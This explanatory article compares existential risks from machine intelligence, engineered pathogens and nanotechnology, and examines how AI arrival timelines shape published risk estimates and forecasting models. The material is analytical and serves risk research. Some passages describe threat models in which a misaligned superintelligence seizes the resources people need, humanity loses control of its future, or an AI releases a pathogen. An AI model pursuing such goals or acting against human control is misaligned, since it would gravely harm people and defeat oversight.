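# When machine intelligence is expected to arrive and how its timing affects the comparison of existential risks

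## Why the arrival date of machine intelligence matters when comparing existential risks

Some researchers think that machine intelligence, synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology could each end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. Machine intelligence here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. People who want to reduce these risks usually choose which one to work on by estimating how probable a catastrophe from each is over some period, such as a century. But the three risks affect one another. An AI capable of causing a catastrophe could probably also change what happens in biology and manufacturing, for better or worse, so the size of the other two risks depends partly on when such an AI arrives.

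### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The usual meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce what that life could become. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept this definition and sorted the possible outcomes into four classes. Humanity might go extinct, stagnate without ever getting near the most advanced technology possible, reach that technology in a way that is dismal and beyond repair, or reach it in good condition and then ruin its prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

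A global catastrophe, by contrast, kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. One example would be a pandemic that killed one person in ten, from which humanity would very probably recover. To explain why the difference might matter so much, Bostrom uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people think the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought it was between the two wars, because killing the last 1% also prevents every life that might have followed over the next billion years. The distinction is needed even if one rejects Parfit's ranking, because the technology most likely to kill a billion people may not be the one most likely to kill everyone.

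No existential catastrophe has happened, so researchers cannot estimate the probability of one from the historical record. Bostrom therefore treats this probability as the degree of belief that a reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. His 2002 paper gives the example of the first atomic bomb test, which some people at the time worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but there was a risk given what people knew then. Every estimate of the dangers from future technology is likewise a judgement that new evidence can change substantially.

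### The three technologies

Two levels of machine intelligence come up repeatedly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as skilled people across most non-physical work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people in practically every field; *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. Forecasters have proposed many other thresholds, so an arrival date means little without a definition of what is arriving. Here, the arrival date is the year in which a stated definition is first met, and a timeline is a probability distribution over that year, often summarised by its median. Two forecasters whose medians are twenty years apart may disagree about the pace of progress, or they may only be using different definitions.

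The usual account of how a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe starts from a mistake about its goals. Bostrom imagines people asking one to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a system with a badly chosen goal would have reason to take the resources that people need to live. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it has goals that people would endorse, and the alignment problem is the problem of giving systems such goals. AI could also be dangerous without any mistake about its goals. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, warned that a single country or group in control of a very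 advanced AI could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms, viruses or their parts, including altering pathogens. It could cause an existential catastrophe if someone released an engineered pathogen, on purpose or by accident, that killed so many people that civilisation never recovered. The Future of Humanity Institute points out that natural selection limits how destructive a pathogen becomes, and that those limits don't necessarily apply to pathogens people design.

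Advanced nanotechnology is hypothetical machinery that builds products molecule by molecule. It has little to do with today's nanomaterials, such as the fine particles in some sunscreens. Bostrom describes a fairly general "assembler" that would take a detailed design, chemical feedstock and energy, and build a large range of objects with every atom in place. He most feared that a malicious person would release microscopic machines that copy themselves and consume or poison the living world. An accidental release, the "grey goo" of popular accounts, worried him less, because engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature. He also took seriously an arms race between states with this technology, in which each side would have a strong incentive to strike first.

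Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard, but an engineered virus or a self-copying machine might require mostly knowledge and modest equipment. The number of people able to cause a disaster with biology or nanotechnology could therefore grow every year, which affects the arithmetic below.

### How a yearly risk adds up

The natural way to describe a danger of this kind is by its hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened already.

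Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 99.9%, so the chance of getting through a hundred is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, which leaves a risk of about 9.5% over the century. In general, a constant yearly rate *r* over *n* years gives a total risk of 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Adding up the hundred yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe in year 60 is possible only if there was none in the first 59. The error is small at low rates, but at 1% a year addition gives 100%, while the correct figure is about 63%.

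Actual yearly risks change over time. The risk from synthetic biology, for example, might rise as the tools spread and then fall as vaccines and early detection improve. A single figure for the century doesn't show these changes. Two worlds could both face a 9.5% risk by 2100, with the risk spread evenly in one and nearly all of it falling in the 2030s in the other. A protective superintelligence that arrived in 2050 could remove a large part of the risk in the first world but almost none in the second.

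### State risk and transition risk

State risks build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable state. Asteroids are the standard example. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, notes that if nobody can deflect asteroids, a collision by 2030 is more likely than a collision by 2029.

A transition risk is a one-off risk that humanity takes in passing from one condition to another, and the launch of the first superintelligence is the clearest candidate. The danger is concentrated around the launch, and its size depends mostly on how well people have prepared. Delaying the launch by ten years therefore does not add ten years' worth of this risk, and may even reduce it if researchers use the time to make progress on alignment. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the concept under the name "step risk". *A simple model of AGI deployment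 risk* (Binder, 2021) attributes the name "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it in his book *The Precipice*.

McAleese combines the two kinds of risk. Total existential risk rises slowly as state risks accumulate, jumps when superintelligence arrives, and then probably stops growing, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence is preventing all further ones. He infers the second possibility from the definition of superintelligence, which seems hasty. The definition implies that such a system would be able to protect humanity, but whether its owners would use it for that, and whether other states would let them, are political questions that a definition can't settle.

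Treating superintelligence as a single launch is also a simplification. Bostrom (2026) acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it may instead arrive through a series of gradual advances and deployments, but he expects the basic trade-offs to still apply.

Synthetic biology and nanotechnology fit the division between state and transition risks less neatly than asteroids and superintelligence do. McAleese counts them both as transition risks, since each involves inventing something dangerous. But the danger continues after the invention. Bostrom's 2002 paper describes a "period of vulnerability" between the first dangerous self-copying machines and the first adequate defences against them. The longer that period lasts, the more chances there are for someone to misuse the machines, as with a state risk. It seems better to say that the invention begins a vulnerable state,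 in which risk accumulates at some yearly rate until defences end it. On this view, two dates matter for each technology, when it becomes dangerous and when protection arrives, and machine intelligence could change either.

### What the arrival of AI does to the other risks

A superintelligence that did what people wanted could end or reduce the other risks. Bostrom suggests that it could counter new bioweapons, help governments avoid war and advise on the likely consequences of large decisions. If it ended the 0.1% yearly risk in the example above after twenty years, that risk would total about 2% instead of 9.5%. Considered alone, this effect makes an early arrival look safer.

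AI could also raise the other risks before it becomes superintelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of AI systems with expert skill in virology and hacking would lower the barriers for people who want to cause a catastrophe. Protective uses will not necessarily come first. *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress, argues that AI will not by default neutralise the risks it creates, and that the order in which its capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive. The comparison of risks therefore depends on more than the date of superintelligence. Much also depends on how long the world spends with AI that is good enough to help an attacker but has not yet made anyone much safer. A high yearly risk might be survivable over a short period but not over a long one.

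Finally, an AI catastrophe could kill the people who would otherwise have faced the other risks. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will cause human extinction in 2040 must think it very unlikely that a pathogen will do so in 2070, however dangerous biology becomes, because nobody would be left to infect. Likewise, an extinction caused by a pathogen in 2035 would prevent one caused by AI in 2040.

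This last effect is easy to overlook when reading published estimates. A low figure for biological risk late in the century could reflect an expectation that AI will have made biology safe by then, or that it will have killed everyone. Somebody choosing a problem to work on would want to know which outcome the forecaster expected.

### How the question developed

Bostrom's 2002 paper ranked the ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end, roughly by how probable he thought each one was. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, with badly programmed superintelligence fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. He offered the ranking tentatively, as a starting point for discussion. He wrote that estimating the probabilities would require knowing, among other things, how likely superintelligence was to arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

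Bostrom also argued that it would be better to develop superintelligence early, before nanotechnology, because superintelligence would help with the dangers of nanotechnology, partly by shortening the wait for defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence. This argument relies on his premise that humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point whatever it does. If humanity could avoid building one indefinitely, bringing the date forward would mean accepting an avoidable risk. The same paper introduced differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first.

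*Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive affects the total existential risk. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, humanity faces the risk from AI and little else. If it comes last, humanity must first survive the other technologies and then face the risk from AI as well. The book did not conclude that developers should hurry, because a later date also leaves more time to learn how to control such a system. Most of the later dispute about timing concerns how to weigh these two considerations.

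McAleese complained in 2022 that researchers had put more effort into predicting when superintelligence would arrive than into asking which date would be best, and that most earlier work had treated its arrival as a fixed and inevitable moment. He asked how AI timelines affect total existential risk, and concluded that delay tends to lower the total if the risk from AI is large compared with all other risks combined, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively small. His work was a final project for a course, and he described the rates he used as very uncertain, but it put the question in a form that can be calculated. Binder's model had done the same a year earlier by weighing a steady background risk against the one-off risk of deploying AGI.

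Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026, comparing humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Each day without surgery carries a small risk of death (a state risk), the operation carries a large one (a transition risk), and a more skilful surgeon may become available if the patient waits. However, his analysis counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Ageing and ordinary disease are by far the largest threats to them, which favours launching machine intelligence earlier than a concern for humanity's long-term survival might. Bostrom leaves for later work the analysis that gives equal weight to future generations, in which existential risk becomes the central concern.

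## Published estimates of the risks this century and the dates they assume

Calculations such as Binder's and McAleese's start from probabilities, which researchers mostly get by asking people for estimates. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the newest comparative figures. In May and June 2026, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. One question concerned a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

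Respondents gave separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in the slow scenario at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The estimate for 2100 was therefore five times higher under rapid progress, and the estimate for 2030 more than twelve times higher.

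If progress is rapid, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one. Dividing the 2% risk from AI in the slow future by 30% gives a total of a little under 7%, so the risk from other causes is roughly five percentage points in both futures. This is only a rough comparison, because medians do not strictly divide and subtract like this. Still, rapid progress seems to add a large risk and remove very little, which counts against the hope that advanced AI will protect people from other dangers. The way respondents classified catastrophes may partly explain this result. Some argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. If terrorists started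 a pandemic with an AI's help, one respondent might count it as AI risk and another as biological risk.

These figures do not separate biology or nanotechnology from the other causes, so a comparison of the three technologies still depends on older estimates.

### The older estimates side by side

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers to an informal questionnaire that participants filled in at an Oxford conference on such risks. Toby Ord published his personal estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). Experts and superforecasters argued over their forecasts for several months in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. In the table, the XPT expert figures for AI come from AI specialists, and those for pathogens come from biology specialists. The XPT totals for all causes come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing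 “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. All the estimates run to 2100 except Ord's, which run to 2120. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

| Estimate | Outcome | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nanotechnology | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 10% | – | – | 15% |
| 2026 panel, experts, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2% | – | – | – |
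| XPT experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 3% | – | 20% |
| XPT superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 0.8% | – | 9% |
| XPT experts | Extinction | 3% | 1% | – | 6% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction | 0.38% | 0.01% | – | 1% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 10% | 3.3% | Part of a 2% group | About 17% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | At least a billion deaths | 5% | 10% | Weapons 10%, accidents 1% | – |
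| Sandberg and Bostrom | Extinction | 5% | 2% | Weapons 5%, accidents 0.5% | 19% |

The ranking depends on which outcome one wants to prevent. The 2008 respondents thought an engineered pandemic twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. They gave AI a 5% chance of each, apparently because they expected an AI disaster on that scale to leave no survivors.

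Respondents also rated nanotechnology weapons as likely as AI to cause extinction. No later survey in the table includes a figure for nanotechnology, for reasons discussed below. Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating their results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. The respondents were also attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they were presumably more worried about them than most people.

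Ord put nanotechnology in a group of "other" human-made risks, together with permanent dystopias, hostile aliens, microbes brought back from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole group 1 in 50. He gave human-made dangers that nobody has yet foreseen 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics. He also warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. That range puts AI between about 3% and 30% and engineered pandemics between about 1% and 10%, so it could reverse their ranking. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a detailed review of the table, argues that even this range is surprisingly narrow for such a topic. The review also points out that Ord never defines "unaligned" AI exactly, so his 10% may or may not include the risk of a dictator using an obedient AI to take permanent control.

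Ord has much better grounds for his low figures than for his high ones. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that our species has survived about 2,000 centuries. At a 1% natural risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the natural risk must be far lower. Engineered pathogens have no comparable record, and someone might design one to kill everyone. Ord therefore puts the risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 and from engineered ones at 1 in 30. He bases this more than three-hundredfold difference on his judgement of what people will try to do and how well they will succeed.

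### The 2022 tournament

The XPT was more careful than the 2008 questionnaire. It ran in four stages from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They first made forecasts alone, then joined teams, exchanged written arguments and revised their figures. The organisers offered prizes for good arguments as well as accuracy.

The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for the long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned a higher score for predicting it well. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, says there is evidence that people who do well at this also make better short-range forecasts, but that nobody knows whether the same is true of long-range ones.

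These were the median forecasts for AI, with extinction defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
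| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimated probability of a catastrophe rises by about 0.23 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 and by 0.14 points a year after that, so they evidently regarded the 2030s and 2040s as the most dangerous decades. The two groups disagreed about both the size and the timing of extinction risk. Superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of the century's extinction risk after 2050, while the experts placed a little under two-thirds of it there.

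The 2026 panel's median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 10%, even assuming rapid progress. This was slightly below the 12% that the XPT experts gave without that assumption. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2022, despite how quickly AI has improved. However, the two groups were made up of different people, and the choice of experts seems to affect the estimates a great deal.

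The tournament's organisers feared that detailed discussion of engineered pathogens would give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked about the worst biological outcomes only in private surveys before and after it. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that 14 biology experts answered the first survey and only 7 answered the last. The published figures are medians from the last survey, so each is the fourth highest of seven answers. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students, and the organisers had recruited some of the experts because they studied existential risk, so the group may not be typical of biologists.

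These seven put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%. The groups were much closer on less extreme outcomes. Biology experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about two and a half times the superforecasters' 4%. Their estimate of the chance that one would kill more than 10% was nearly four times the superforecasters'. Both groups therefore considered a terrible engineered pandemic quite possible, but they disagreed about whether one could kill nearly everybody.

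The experts' reasons for thinking so are unclear. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, lower than the superforecasters'. Perhaps they expected the danger to come later in the century. Williams suggests they may not have connected their overall estimate with their estimates of particular events, or may have been thinking of something the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself.

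The gap also affects how the risk from AI compares with the risk from engineered pathogens. The XPT specialists rated extinction from AI three times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, and Ord's ratio for existential catastrophe is also three to one. The superforecasters rated extinction from AI 38 times as likely. Dividing money between the two problems according to these figures would give very different results for the two groups, even though both put AI first.

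### Why the groups disagreed

In the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after several months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biology and nuclear weapons. The disagreement therefore probably comes partly from more general views about how easily civilisation could collapse, and not only from specialist knowledge of AI.

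Recruitment may explain some of this. According to the full report, as quoted in a reader's comment beneath the institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Existential risk is a major concern in that movement. Another commenter notes that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Those who remained may have had an unusual interest in the subject. The superforecasters' agreement with one another isn't strong evidence that they were right. They did better than the experts at reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar explains that this was because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

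How a question is asked can matter even more than who answers it. In a related survey of the public, people's estimates of the risk of extinction were about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute, replying to a comment on the announcement, said the size of the effect had surprised its researchers, though he expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible. They probably are, but even a much smaller effect would make it unwise to rely on the difference between 0.01% and 0.001%.

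The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI risk, and reported the findings in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. As with pathogens, the large disagreements between the two groups are about the most extreme outcomes.

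### How a century total conceals a timeline

An estimate of AI risk "by 2100" combines the chance that a sufficiently capable AI arrives by then with the danger if it does. Ord estimated the two separately, telling Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50% chance of something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if that happens. Multiplying them gives his 10% estimate of AI risk this century. As McAleese notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Ord also assumed that people would make a serious effort to prevent the catastrophe.

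Suppose two people accept Ord's estimate of a 20% risk if such an AI arrives. One is 90% sure that it will arrive by 2100, and the other thinks the chance is 25%. Their estimates of the total risk from AI this century are then 18% and 5%. The first person seems much more afraid of AI, even though both agree on how dangerous it would be if it arrived.

Two people can also give the same estimate for different reasons. One might think AI is certain to arrive this century and has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Another might think it has only a 20% chance of arriving, but a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Both would report a 10% risk for the century. If AI arrived next year, the first person's estimate would stay at 10% and the second's would rise to 50%. A government planning around a published total of 10% can't tell from that figure which view it is relying on.

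The total also leaves out the date. If two people are certain that AI will arrive and accept the 20%, but one expects it in 2035 and the other in 2095, both will report a risk of about 20% by 2100 (assuming that any catastrophe follows quickly). But the first expects nearly all of that risk to have passed by 2050, when the second expects none of it to have begun. The second also expects humanity to face engineered pathogens for sixty more years without a superintelligence to help. Someone who expects AI in 2105 will report almost no AI risk this century, however dangerous they think AI is.

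The tournament's organisers partly separated these questions in their final survey by asking participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms society to a comparable degree. Hadshar compares the answers with the same people's earlier forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the later question covered extinction from any cause.

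The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070, and still six times with it, so most of the disagreement was about something other than AGI's arrival date. Part of it was probably about how soon disaster would follow. When the question ran to 2200 instead of 2100, under the same assumption, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3% while the experts' rose only to 7%. The superforecasters apparently thought that most of the danger would come more than thirty years after AGI, too late to count towards this century's risk.

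### How the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out

Some of the XPT's 172 questions had answers within a few years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of them, on subjects from AI to climate technology. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The institute also looked at three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (academic knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Across these and the Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

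The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' forecasts about AI give little reason to put more trust in their figures for extinction. Both groups had been too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts' median forecasts for these were further from the truth. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the existing trend. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters doesn't show whether the high or the low estimates are better.

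Anyone who estimated a low risk for the century because they expected slow progress now has a reason to raise that estimate, given the AI results. In the final survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was still only 1% on the assumption of AGI by 2070, which suggests that correcting the date would not have brought them near the experts' 6%. They might give a higher figure for AGI in 2030 than in 2065, since people would have less time to prepare, but the survey did not distinguish between the two. Most of the disagreement is about whether people could control a much more capable system, and test scores and mathematics medals provide little evidence about that.

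Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

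## When machine intelligence is expected to arrive

Forecasters have two main ways to estimate when machine intelligence will arrive. They ask well-informed people, or they measure how quickly AI is improving at some kind of work and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. In 2026, a large panel of experts gave a date around 2050 for AGI, while forecasts from a prominent model gave dates around 2030 for a narrower milestone, the full automation of programming. The gap is large enough to affect the comparison of risks.

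### What AI researchers have answered

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2014) asked four groups of researchers when a machine would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from about 170 respondents were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents were told to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how hard the problem is, but a comparison of existential risks also needs to account for the possibility that a war or pandemic stops research and delays AI.

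AI Impacts, a research group, has since run several larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. The answers to its 2023 survey depended heavily on the wording. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that was better than people at every task could also do every job. The second milestone should therefore come no later than the first, yet the respondents put it 69 years later. Perhaps thinking about whole jobs reminded them of difficulties they missed when thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

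The form of the question also changed the answers a great deal. AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely machine intelligence was to arrive by a given year, and asked others for the year by which its arrival would reach a given probability. Those given fixed years tended to expect a later arrival. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the group's previous survey, conducted only a year before. Recent news or the phrasing of a question can evidently move a survey median by more than a decade, so it would be unwise to base a decision on the exact year.

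### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI strictly, as a system that is on sale and outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, by the standards of 2025, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. An AI that could prove any theorem and write any program, but was a mediocre negotiator, would not qualify.

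The institute asked panellists how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year they would expect this if it does happen. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, and the year 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the experts gave that only an 80% chance. To get the chance of AGI by a given year, one has to multiply the two figures:

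- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall median is the year in which the conditional probability multiplied by 0.8 reaches 50%, so the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the overall median is about 2057 or 2058. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures in the same way gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

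This calculation is rough because the institute took the median of each answer separately. The expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date, so multiplying the medians doesn't necessarily describe any one person's view. Combining each panellist's answers first and then taking the median of the results would be better, and could give a date some years earlier or later.

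The remaining 20% also covers very different futures. AGI might prove too difficult or too expensive, governments might ban it, or a catastrophe might kill so many people that no panel would be left to reach an agreement. A low probability of AGI is reassuring about AI risk in some of these cases, but not if the reason is a catastrophe.

### Extrapolating from what AI can already do

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of its researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and have revised it twice. Earlier modellers had mostly estimated how much computation the human brain performs, or how much it would take to train something comparable, and predicted that AI would match people when computers could supply that amount.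 Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report used this method and gave a median estimate of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks measurements of AI systems now provide better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

The first version of the model starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it took people to do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon on record was an hour and a half. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

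The modellers then choose the 80% horizon that AI would need to reach their first milestone, the automated coder. This milestone arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess for the required horizon was one year.

A simple extrapolation suggests that the automated coder would arrive in the middle of 2029. The horizon has to double a little more than nine times to grow from 3.1 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, which takes about three years at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling. At his earlier estimate of five and a half months, the automated coder would arrive about a year later. Tripling the threshold to three years of work, his previous guess, adds only six months.

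The full model changes this extrapolation in several ways. It measures progress against effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Developers can increase it by using more chips or by finding methods that need less computation for the same result. The modellers expect the supply of chips, money and researchers to grow more slowly after a few years, which would delay the milestone.

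They also include a feedback effect. As AI does more of the AI research, software efficiency improves faster, which produces better AI. But ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so doubling research effort does not keep doubling the rate of progress.

The most disputed change is to the shape of the curve. An AI that could do anything a person can do, however long it took, would have an infinite time horizon. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore think the doublings must eventually come faster and faster, even without more research effort. Nobody knows when this will start or how strong the effect will be. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions in December 2025, the automated coder arrives in 2029 if the curve bends upwards and in 2034 if it does not. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points out that changing the single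 parameter that controls this bend could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

### Measuring the help that programmers get

The AI Futures Project revised the model in August 2026, partly because of this weakness. The project now gives most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that the excess of this factor over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was then 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that programmers become dispensable at an uplift of about 20. The excess would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so programmers would become dispensable in the spring of 2028.

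The current uplift is not well known. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considered its range too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting the same calculation from 4 gives the autumn of 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030, so even this large disagreement about the current uplift changes the date by less than three years. The date depends much more on the assumption that the growth will stay exponential until the end.

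A reader of the AI Futures Project objected that making programmers many times faster is different from replacing them, since an AI might multiply a programmer's output and still achieve nothing alone. The reply was that AI will gradually take over the work until nothing is left for people, so the speedup, or uplift, measures how far this has gone. That seems right for most of the work. But if a 20-fold uplift means that people still do a twentieth of the tasks, those will probably be the hardest to automate, and we can't use the earlier growth rate of uplift to predict how long automating them will take.

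The August revision also added a method that extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same few people chose the assumptions for each method. They acknowledged that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. All three methods also extrapolate from the same short period of unusually fast progress.

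### From automated programming to superintelligence

An automated coder would still need people to decide which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and the second stage of its model lasts until an AI matches the best human researcher at it. AI can then do all AI research without people. In the third stage, the model calculates how quickly such an AI could improve its successors until they reach superintelligence.

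Whether this becomes an explosion depends on whether better research taste, which makes each experiment more valuable, outweighs the growing amount of research needed for each further improvement. Under the median assumptions of December 2025, it does not. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year, and a 60% chance within three.

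Kokotajlo expects a faster transition than Lifland does from the first AI that can do its own research to superintelligence, mostly because he thinks AI's research taste will improve more quickly. Lifland explained on the AI Futures Project's site that using his own lower estimate of this improvement in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the transition from 1 year to 1.75 years. Either would leave governments little time to prepare defences.

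### How the modellers' dates have moved

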